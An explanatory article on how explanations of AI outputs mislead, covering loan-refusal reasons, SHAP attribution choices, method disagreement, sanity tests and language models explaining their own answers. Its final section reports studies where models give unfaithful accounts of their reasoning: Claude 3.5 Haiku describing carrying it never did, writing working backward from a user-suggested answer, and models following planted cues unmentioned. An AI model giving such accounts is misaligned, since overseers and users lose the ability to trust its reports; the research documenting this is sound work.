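# Misleading explanations of AI models: when the explainer or the audience cannot check them

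## What an explanation claims, and what it takes to check it

An explanation of an AI model's output is any account a person receives of why the model gave it. It may be a chart of influential factors or a paragraph of reasons, and it may come from software, the model itself or an analyst relaying what the software produced. People use explanations to decide whether to accept or contest an output, so a misleading one can do harm even when the model works well. Often neither the person giving the explanation nor the person receiving it knows enough to notice that it is misleading.

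Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender's model estimates the chance that she will default, and the lender refuses her because the estimate is above its cut-off. US law requires the lender to tell her its principal reasons, and its letter gives one, "length of employment". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes this wording from the official sample form, along with other reasons such as "bankruptcy" and "no credit file".

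She will probably read more into the letter than it claims. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of the rule in *Comment for 1002.9*. Reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" even where "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. The rule also doesn't require a particular method for picking the reasons. A lender may list the factors on which her score falls furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

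### Four questions about one letter

"Is this right?" sounds like one question to ask of the letter. It is really four:

- Is the model's output correct? Would she in fact have defaulted?
- Is the explanation faithful? Did length of employment really drive the model's estimate?
- Is its content true of the world? Has she really been in her job for only a short time?
- Has she understood it?

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

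Suppose the refused applicant would have repaid every instalment. The refusal is then a mistake, even if the model did weigh her short employment, she did start the job four months ago, and she reads the letter exactly as the lender meant it. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call this a failure of decision accuracy in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They distinguish it from explanation accuracy because either can fail without the other. Checking whether an output is correct requires knowing the outcome, and nobody can see whether she would have repaid a loan she never got. The lender can only look at how the model's estimates turned out for similar people who did borrow.

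In another version of the story, she would have defaulted and has been in the job four months, but the model based its estimate on her heavy card borrowing and would have refused her even after ten years with the same employer. The letter is sensible and clear, but unfaithful. Such a letter can do more harm than confusing one applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a lender could give an innocuous reason when the real basis was a legally protected characteristic. To catch this, someone needs access to the model, or at least the ability to feed it altered applications and see how the estimate changes. Knowing a lot about credit or about the applicant does not help.

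A faithful explanation can also be false about the world. For example, the applicant may have worked for her employer for nine years, while the lender's file shows four months because the company changed its name and the record started again. The explanation is faithful because the model did use the four-month figure. The model's output could even be correct, if she would have defaulted anyway for reasons that appear in no file. The applicant can tell that the explanation is false without access to the model, because she knows when she started work.

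The advice that readers draw from a reason is harder to check, and Barocas and colleagues describe several ways it can go wrong. An applicant who is told that her income is too low may move to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and a model that scores both may refuse her again. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job and mark down those with five or more, so her chances would improve for a while and then fall as she stayed longer. Or the lender might retrain the model before she reapplies. In each case the stated reason was faithful when the lender gave it. Whether acting on it will work depends on how her circumstances change together and on what the lender does next, neither of which is in the model.

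Even if the refusal is correct, the reason faithful and the employment record accurate, the applicant may misunderstand the letter. She might conclude that length of employment is the factor this lender cares about most for everybody, which nothing in the letter supports. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured how often people make this kind of leap. They showed 200 people in the UK, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease. The models were simple enough to read directly and the explanations matched them exactly, so any error was the reader's. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

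With a chart of how the prediction changes as two inputs change, 85% of participants correctly judged the statement that the explanation settled. With a bar chart of each factor's overall importance, 68% did. On the statements that the explanation left open, the best result for any kind of explanation was 39%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Participants using either of these two charts did significantly worse than that. With the bar chart, people who read too much into it were also more confident than people who saw its limits. The participants were paid to answer a quiz and had no loan or diagnosis of their own at stake. An anxious applicant might read either more carefully or less carefully. Still, the design shows that checking whether readers understand an explanation requires asking them about what it leaves out.

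### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to check by reading, because an unfaithful explanation can look perfect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that if people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. So even a panel of experts rating explanations is measuring plausibility.

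A false explanation can improve people's decisions, so better decisions don't show that an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

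Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, mostly by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open problem, since the tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Shanklin and colleagues use a loan refusal to show that imprecise measurement is not the only problem. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One attribution method, designed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint effect among the factors that produce it. It splits the 4 evenly, so each of the two interacting factors gets 2. A letter with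 room for two reasons then lists late payments and inquiries.

Yet correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting anything the letter lists. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the letter would give her no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would change the score would fix this case but fail in the opposite one, where either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither any weight. Whether the letter is faithful depends on what "principal reason" means, which the mathematics does not settle. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that an explanation always loses something because it simplifies. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and which inputs, than demand a yes or no.

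### Kinds of explanation

The refusal letter is an old and simple form of explanation. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. SHAP, a widely used software package, produces these attributions. A heat map does the same for an image, such as a scan, by colouring the regions that contributed most. An explanation by similar cases points to past examples: this bird is a cardinal because it resembles the cardinals in the training data.

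A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of a lender that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. Barocas and colleagues observe that counterfactuals pick out near misses, the things easiest to change, while principal reasons tend to pick out the worst deficiencies. Our applicant could get "length of employment" as a principal reason and "had you earned $5,000 more" as a counterfactual, and both would be faithful. The counterfactual is more practical, but it could leave her believing that the outcome was within her control when the decision depended mostly on something she cannot change.

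Language models add two more kinds of explanation. The first is the reasons a model writes out for its answer. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that current training pushes these explanations towards sounding right at the expense of faithfulness. The second is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A trace can be coherent and stick to the user's question without being a faithful record of that work, though it looks like one because it comes before the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers often confuse faithfulness with these other qualities.

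Apart from the reasoning trace, most of these are post-hoc explanations, meaning that something other than the original computation produces them after the output exists. The alternative is a model simple enough for people to read, such as a short decision tree, though Jacovi and Goldberg also want evidence that people can read it.

Explanations also differ in scope. The letter concerns one output, while a chart that ranks factors across all applicants concerns the whole model. The two can differ sharply, because a factor that hardly matters for most people may cause one application to be rejected. Many participants in Xuan and colleagues' study missed this difference and used a chart of overall importance to infer whether a factor had raised or lowered one person's risk, which the chart did not show.

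### Agreeing with a model and judging well

Suppose a loan officer reviews each of the model's recommendations before the lender acts. The officer can follow or reject a recommendation, and it can be right or wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the usual terms for these combinations, which fit in a small table.

| | Officer follows the model | Officer rejects the model |
|---|---|---|
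| Model right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance requires both following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. An officer who follows every recommendation will follow all the correct ones without exercising any judgement.

A rise in agreement with the model is therefore not evidence of better decisions. For example, a lender might add a persuasive explanation to every recommendation from a model that is right on 70 of 100 applications and wrong on the other 30.

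| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 30) | 12 | 27 |
| Agreement with the model | 68 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 66 |

If the officer follows *a* right recommendations and *b* wrong ones, agreement is *a* + *b*. Correct decisions number *a* + (30 − *b*), because rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer when the only choices are to lend or refuse. The explanations raised *a* by 7 and *b* by 15, so agreement went up by 22 while correct decisions went down by 8. The same agreement of 90 could have come from following all 70 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, which would make 80 decisions correct. Nobody can tell these cases apart without knowing which recommendations were right.

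The four-cell table doesn't show whether a person who agreed with the model relied on it. An officer who had already decided to refuse may see the model recommend refusal and agree without relying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies this problem in simple counts of accepted advice. Some researchers therefore record the person's own answer before showing them the model's. Definitions of over-reliance also differ, and a figure means little without the definition used. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the model's wrong one. Under the simpler definition, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes, over-reliance also includes people who start with the same wrong answer as the model and keep it, even though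 the model didn't change their answer.

### Who is in a position to check

The knowledge needed to check an explanation is usually split among the people and tools that handle it. An explanation method such as SHAP uses the model and the data in the file, so it cannot detect that an applicant's employment record is wrong. The analyst who runs the method can probe faithfulness by altering inputs or comparing methods, given the time and the skill, but seldom knows whether the record is accurate either. The manager who gets the analyst's chart typically has neither the model nor the case file, and can judge only plausibility, meaning whether the chart fits what people in the business already believe.

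A domain expert, such as a loan officer or a physician, can often judge whether the output makes sense and whether the stated facts are true. But this expertise does not tell them how the model produced the output. A physician who agrees with a highlighted region on a scan has confirmed that the region matters medically, but the model may not have used it.

The affected person knows things that nobody else in the chain does. According to the CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), one purpose of telling consumers why they were refused is to let them correct mistakes when the lender acted on bad information. The agency withdrew the circular in 2025, though Shanklin and colleagues note that the legal duty to give accurate reasons still stands. But a consumer can correct only what the letter leads her to check, and the lender chooses what goes in it. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender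 that tells her what would get her a loan must first choose an interest rate for that loan, and could choose the most profitable one.

A regulator that can demand the model, the files and the repayment records could in principle check the output, the faithfulness of the reasons and many of the facts for thousands of applicants. It would still have to ask the applicants how they understood the letter.

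## How feature attributions go wrong, and the tests that catch it

The numbers in a feature attribution depend on how the method works, even though they look like measurements. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many misleading charts to choices that users rarely see, such as what the software substitutes for an input it treats as missing.

### How SHAP divides a score

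SHAP borrows its arithmetic from game theory, where a Shapley value is a player's share of a payoff that several players earned together. Imagine the players arriving one at a time. Each gets credit for the amount by which the payoff rises when they arrive. Since that amount depends on who is already there, the rule averages it over every possible order of arrival. In a feature attribution the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for this person and its average output. The share of input *i* is

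φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *n* is the number of inputs. The term v(S) is the output to expect from the model when only the inputs in S are available. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S arrive before *i*.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the conditions that single out this rule. Inputs that always add the same amount get equal credit, an input that never adds anything gets none, and an input's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of its credits in each. These conditions do not determine v. A model with ten inputs cannot run on only three, so the software has to fill in the other seven, and there are two standard ways to do this.

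### One model, two charts

Suppose a lender's model computes an approval score as 0.2 + 0.4 × income, where income is 0 (low) for half of applicants and 1 (high) for the other half. The lender's file also contains a postcode variable that always equals income, but the model does not use it. An applicant with both at 1 scores 0.6. The average score is 0.4, so a feature attribution chart divides the difference of 0.2 between income and postcode.

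The *interventional* version of SHAP fills in missing inputs with values from applicants in general, while the *conditional* version uses values only from applicants who match this one on the available inputs.

| Inputs available | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Income | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Postcode | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

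The versions differ only when postcode is available and income is missing. The interventional version then samples from everybody's incomes, which gives 0.4. The conditional version samples only from the incomes of people with postcode 1, which are all high, so it gives 0.6.

Two inputs can arrive in two orders. In the interventional version, income adds 0.2 in both orders and postcode adds nothing, so income gets 0.20 and postcode gets 0. In the conditional version, whichever input arrives first adds 0.2 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.10.

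A regulator checking for discrimination by neighbourhood would draw opposite conclusions from the two charts. From the interventional chart, the regulator would conclude that postcode plays no part in the score. That is true of the formula, but it would be wrong to infer that neighbourhoods fare alike, because everyone in one area scores 0.6 and everyone in the other scores 0.2. From the conditional chart, the regulator would conclude that postcode counts as much as income, and might order the lender to stop using it. The order would change no scores, because the formula doesn't use postcode.

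Now suppose the lender switches to scoring postcode, with 0.2 + 0.4 × postcode. Every applicant's score stays the same, and so does the conditional chart, so it cannot reveal which of the two variables the lender uses. The interventional chart changes to 0 for income and 0.20 for postcode. The regulator therefore needs the interventional version to find out what the formula contains. Comparing scores by postcode, without any attribution, is a simpler way to find out whether neighbourhoods fare differently.

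*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a similar case and calls the conditional result misleading. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues think the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending website LendingClub and ranked each applicant's inputs by both versions. They then reset up to ten inputs to the average, starting from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For a linear model this is almost guaranteed, since an input's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and resetting the input removes that amount. In a second experiment, they simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional version found more of those 40, because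 it spreads credit to genes that vary together with the ones the model picked.

An analyst can make this choice without noticing. In SHAP's tool for tree-based models, the choice is a setting that defaults to "auto", and according to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), the tool computes the interventional version whenever the analyst supplies reference data. The list of variables also affects the attributions. Kumar and colleagues show that two fairness audits of one model can differ just because one auditor counts a redundant variable as an input. In the example, dropping postcode from the conditional chart raises income's attribution from 0.10 to 0.20.

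The interventional version runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a high income in the low-income postcode. This does no harm in the example, but a complex model may give odd outputs on cases unlike any in its training data, and these then affect the chart. A dishonest provider can also build a model whose explanations hide which inputs it uses.

### When fixing one thing changes nothing

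When the inputs are independent of one another, the two versions give the same chart, but that chart can still mislead. Suppose a model approves people who have both a steady job and a clean credit record (output 1) and refuses everyone else (output 0). The four combinations of job and credit status are equally common, so the average output is 0.25. One applicant has neither a steady job nor a clean credit record.

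With no inputs known, the expected output is 0.25. Revealing that either condition is unmet lowers it to 0, and revealing the other leaves it at 0. The condition revealed first is assigned the whole −0.25, so each condition's average over the two orders is −0.125.

The chart seems to show two equal obstacles, so she finds a steady job and reapplies. The model refuses her again with the same output of 0, but her chart now shows +0.125 for the job and −0.375 for the credit record. If she had fixed both, the output would have risen by 1, four times the total that her first chart divided between them.

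The arithmetic is correct, but it compares her with an average output of 0.25, which no applicant ever gets, and she wanted a comparison with someone the model approved. Kumar and colleagues give another example, in which the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and both x and the score average 0. A person at x = 1 has the highest possible score and an attribution of +2. Because x is above average, that person might conclude that raising it further would help, but any change would lower the score. Sarpong and Commey have found this misreading in published research that claims raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the input's attribution.

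### When methods disagree

LIME, the main alternative to SHAP for tabular data, makes altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. Other methods use gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each input would change the output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

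The same researchers then compared six methods. One model was a neural network that used seven facts about criminal defendants to predict their risk ratings by COMPAS, a tool for estimating reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the seven inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels hardly agreed (0.001).

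To study how people choose between conflicting charts, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 researchers and practitioners. The participants picked SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, while the equivalent figure for the least popular method was 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one chart fitted their intuition better. The survey gave them no model to probe, so they could hardly have tested either chart. Still, an analyst who chooses by intuition is choosing the chart that seems more plausible, and that chart will probably look sensible to the manager too.

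Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's widely noticed finding that 86% used arbitrary rules or had no method appears to rest on these 14 answers, so it is a rough indication at best.

Sarpong and Commey propose a more orderly procedure. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide it among the same inputs, then compares how they fill in missing inputs and what reference group they use. The analyst then reruns both methods with more samples to see how much of the difference is noise. Only a conflict that remains after these checks is a real disagreement. The two postcode charts do not really disagree, because they fill in missing inputs differently and so answer different questions, and both are correct.

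Newer research finds that a single method can also produce conflicting charts:

- **Random sampling.** Exact Shapley values need every combination of inputs, so most software samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how the same model and the same case can get different attributions when only the random seed changes.
- **Data preparation.** In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the experimenters kept a classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with age bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases. Yet in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP attribution changed greatly while the class stayed the same.
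- **Choice of model.** *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models can agree on their predictions and still get different SHAP attributions. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained four similarly accurate models to identify people who had had a heart attack. Body mass index ranked third among ten factors in one model and last in two others.

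In the last case, every chart may be faithful to its own model, but it would be a mistake to read any of them as a ranking of what causes heart attacks.

Some of this conflict is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. For example, if income and postcode are strongly correlated, equally accurate models could rely on either. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change from model to model, so it isn't stable. Keeping the same order for every model makes the ranking wrong about some of them, and the only other option is to leave the two inputs unranked, which makes it incomplete.

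*XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool that shows where SHAP and LIME differ in the direction or size they assign to the same values, with German credit data as one test case. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. But agreement is weak evidence of a good explanation, since the two versions of SHAP agreed perfectly about the applicant with no job and a poor credit record.

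### When a faithful explanation tells the reader nothing

If a lender explains a score of 0.6 by stating that the model computed 0.6, the explanation is perfectly faithful but useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to introduce a mathematical definition of what a reader learns from an explanation.

The reader starts with a set of models that she considers possible, for example all decision trees. When she sees the output for her own case, she can rule out every model that would have given a different one. Call the remaining set F_predict. Then she gets the explanation and rules out every model that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of other cases and list all the patterns of predictions that each set of models could produce on it. The explanation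 is informative if F_explain can produce fewer patterns, with some probability above zero:

Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

Here "|S" means that we count only predictions on the sample. If the explanation is uninformative, reading it doesn't rule out any more predictions about other people.

How much she can learn from an attribution depends on what she already knows about the model. The interventional chart shows 0.20 for income. If she knows that the score is a straight-line function of income and that income averages 0.5, she can work out any other applicant's score from their income. Her own income of 1 is 0.5 above average, so the slope must be 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.4, and since her score is 0.6, the score at zero income must be 0.2. If she knew only that the score depended on income in some way, all she could learn from the same 0.20 is that she scored 0.2 above average.

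Günther and colleagues proved results for explanations based on gradients, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. Anchors are rules such as "applicants with income above this level and no missed payments usually get the same decision".

| Explanation | Informative for | Uninformative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Linear functions; smooth functions whose slope is limited and cannot change abruptly | Differentiable functions in general; linear functions with tiny ripples added |
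| SHAP (interventional) | Decision trees with limited depth | Decision trees of any depth; sums of one-input trees of any depth |
| Anchors with exceptions | Decision trees with limited depth | Decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactuals, any case with the other decision | Decision trees with limited depth | Decision trees of any depth; continuous functions |

Anchors without exceptions and counterfactuals guaranteed to be the nearest are informative for trees of any depth, because they establish the decision for a whole region of inputs. In practice, the methods used to search for counterfactuals do not guarantee finding the nearest one.

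A person's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact input value with hers. If inputs are continuous, like income to the penny, randomly chosen people share none with her. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore give all those people any outputs without changing her SHAP values. Limiting the tree to depth K prevents this, because it can then have at most 2ᴷ different outputs. Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

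*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a related result for a broad class of methods whose attributions add up to the model's output. Two models can receive the same attribution for a case even though, near that case, the output of one rises with an input and the output of the other falls. Someone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess which of the two models it describes.

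These strong results are about what a reader can conclude with certainty. A reader who thinks wildly irregular models are unlikely might still be able to draw probable conclusions, and Günther and colleagues leave that question to future work. They accept that post-hoc explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data, but advise sending information about the model's complexity along with the chart when people need to rely on a conclusion. Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the researchers, has announced an invited talk at NeurIPS (2026) on what this means for European law. Its abstract proposes adding concrete, valid interpretations to explanations.

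An explanation counts as informative if it rules out even one pattern of predictions. If the job and credit conditions were cut-offs on continuous scales, that model would be a tree of depth two, for which SHAP is informative, but the applicant's chart would still have misled her.

### Testing an attribution

Nobody has an answer key for a complex model. Tests therefore change something whose effect is predictable and check whether the attribution responds.

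Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what an image classifier has learned. They made maps for a trained classifier, such as a map for a photograph of a bird. They then replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps after each step. A model with random weights cannot recognise birds, so the maps should change. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, another popular method, gave nearly the same maps throughout. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its maps still showed the outline of the bird, but their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals.

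The researchers also shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a model to memorise the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a normal model. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. A simple edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures much like some of the heat maps. So when a map neatly outlines the bird, the outline may come from the photograph rather than the model.

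Randomisation can expose an attribution that ignores the model, but it cannot show that an attribution which responds to the model describes it correctly. Both postcode charts would pass, since replacing the 0.4 in the formula with a random number changes both. Failing is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that results depend on the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. The test requires access to the model's weights, and shuffling labels also requires the training data and the means to retrain the model, so a developer can run it but a customer who can only send cases to the model cannot.

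Removing inputs is an easier test. The tester blanks out or replaces the inputs that the chart ranks highest, and checks whether this changes the output more than removing random inputs does. Anyone who can submit altered cases can do this, including an outside auditor. The test exposes charts that rank irrelevant inputs highly. But an image with half its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Changing one input at a time also misses combinations like the missing job and the poor credit record. Testing pairs would catch them, but 20 inputs make 190 pairs, and some effects involve three or more inputs.

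A variant that needs more compute removes the top-ranked inputs from the whole dataset and trains a new model on what remains, so the model is used to the gaps. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the ranking passes. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but correlated inputs can make it give the wrong result. Without income, a retrained model would use postcode instead and be just as accurate, so the correct interventional chart would fail.

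Testers can check an attribution method against a known answer by planting a cause themselves. For text, the tester adds a marker word to the training examples of one category, trains a model, and confirms that it relies on the word. A good attribution method should then rank the word near the top. If it doesn't, it has missed a cause that is certainly there. The images with several objects in the 2021 study follow the same principle. However, a method that finds a single planted word may still miss a subtle combination of inputs. Only someone who can train models can run the test, and it assesses the method in general, so it can't establish whether one particular applicant's chart is right.

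An analyst can check stability with the ordinary software and access to the model's outputs. Rerunning the method with different random seeds shows how much of the chart is noise, and slightly changing the case shows whether near-identical people get similar explanations. In the experiment with age bands, the change in SHAP's attribution for age exceeded its normal variation between runs in all six set-ups, while LIME's did so in only two, partly because LIME varied more to begin with. Stability checks can identify charts that nobody should rely on, such as one in which the top two factors swap places on every run, but they miss charts that are wrong in the same way each time. Every chart in the two worked examples is perfectly stable. Instability can also come from the model itself, which may treat near-identical people differently.

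Because the tests measure different things, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. They also recommend stating the reference group, the rule for filling in missing inputs, and the number of samples. A manager who receives only the chart could at least ask for these results and details.

### Models that people can read directly

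The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that people should stop explaining complex models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Günther and colleagues quote her as saying that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". The worked examples support her argument. A regulator who could read the formula 0.2 + 0.4 × income would not have to choose between two charts, and an applicant who could read the rule "approve only if both conditions hold" would not expect a new job to be enough for approval.

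How much accuracy a complex model adds depends on the task. This matters because people usually defend post-hoc methods as a way to keep that accuracy and still get an explanation. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the inputs, predicted the COMPAS ratings with 84% accuracy. A neural network did equally well, and two kinds of tree-based model reached 83% and 82%. On the German credit data, logistic regression reached 74%, and the others ranged from 69% to 75%. The credit test had only 200 applicants, so differences of a few points mean little. On these two datasets, the complex models offered no clear gain to justify the trouble of explaining them. The comparison does not extend to images or long texts, where nobody has a short formula that works.

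Another reply is that people may read a simple model and still judge badly. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do. But they were no better at following it when it was right, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. The formula also leaves out what is in the data, so the regulator could not learn from 0.2 + 0.4 × income that scores split exactly by postcode.

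A model can be too large to read but still limited enough for SHAP to be informative. A decision tree of depth ten, for example, can have 1,024 endpoints, far too many for an applicant to read, but SHAP is still informative provided that someone tells her about the depth limit.

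## When a language model explains its own answer

A loan officer who uses a language model can ask it "Why did you refuse her?" and get a clear explanation without a separate tool such as SHAP. But the model generates this explanation the same way it generates its other text, with no step that looks up how it reached the refusal.

A language model writes by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next, given the text so far. When the officer asks why the model refused the application, that text includes the application, the refusal and the question, and the model adds the kind of reason that usually follows. If the application shows four months in the current job, "short employment" is a likely answer whether or not it affected the refusal. Some of the internal activity behind the refusal is still available to the model while it writes its reply, so an accurate report is possible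 in principle. Ordinary training does little to produce one, because the people who write and rate the training examples cannot see that activity and can only reward reasons that sound right.

Sarkar (2024) calls a language model's explanations of its own answers "exoplanations", because they look like explanations but cannot reflect the mechanism behind the output. A SHAP chart can also mislead, but its numbers come from running the model. In *Mind the Gap*, researchers asked models of various sizes to explain classifications they had just made. The explanations largely agreed with human judgement about what mattered in the text, but they did not fully match the models' actual reasoning.

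People do something similar. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices as an onlooker would, using general ideas about what causes such choices.

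### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared a model's explanation of its own answer with the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as an example. The Anthropic researchers broke the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into components that each respond to something recognisable, and mapped which components drive which others. They then asked the model to add 36 and 59.

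The model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other found the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach. The answer is correct, the arithmetic is valid and any reader can follow it, so the answer to three of the four questions about an explanation is yes. But the map showed no carrying. The model had learned one way to add and had learned from human text how people describe adding, and nothing in its training forced the two to match.

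The researchers also tested the map by changing components. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in other texts, including one where the model had to supply the year 1995. When they replaced it with the component for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as the map implied. However, the maps are incomplete, and the researchers published cases where their method had worked. The example therefore proves that such a mismatch can happen, but doesn't show how common it is.

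A second pair of examples concerns reasoning that the model writes before its answer. One problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, and the map showed it doing so. Another required 5 times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. The researchers added to this prompt that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. In its working, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the map, it had found 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its working to reach that one. In the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever they suggested.

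### Planting a cue

Tracing of this kind takes specialist tools and access to the model's internals. Most researchers use a simpler experiment that anyone who can send questions to a model could run. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, carried it out in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
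3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer that the cue pointed to.
4. Check whether the written reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

Only the cue changed between the two runs, so it probably caused the switch, and reasoning that does not mention it probably leaves out a cause. The experiment is a version of the planted-word test for attributions. Its results are somewhat noisy, because an uncertain model may switch after any change in wording and sometimes pick the suggested answer by chance.

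In the best-known early experiment, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed reasoning for their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

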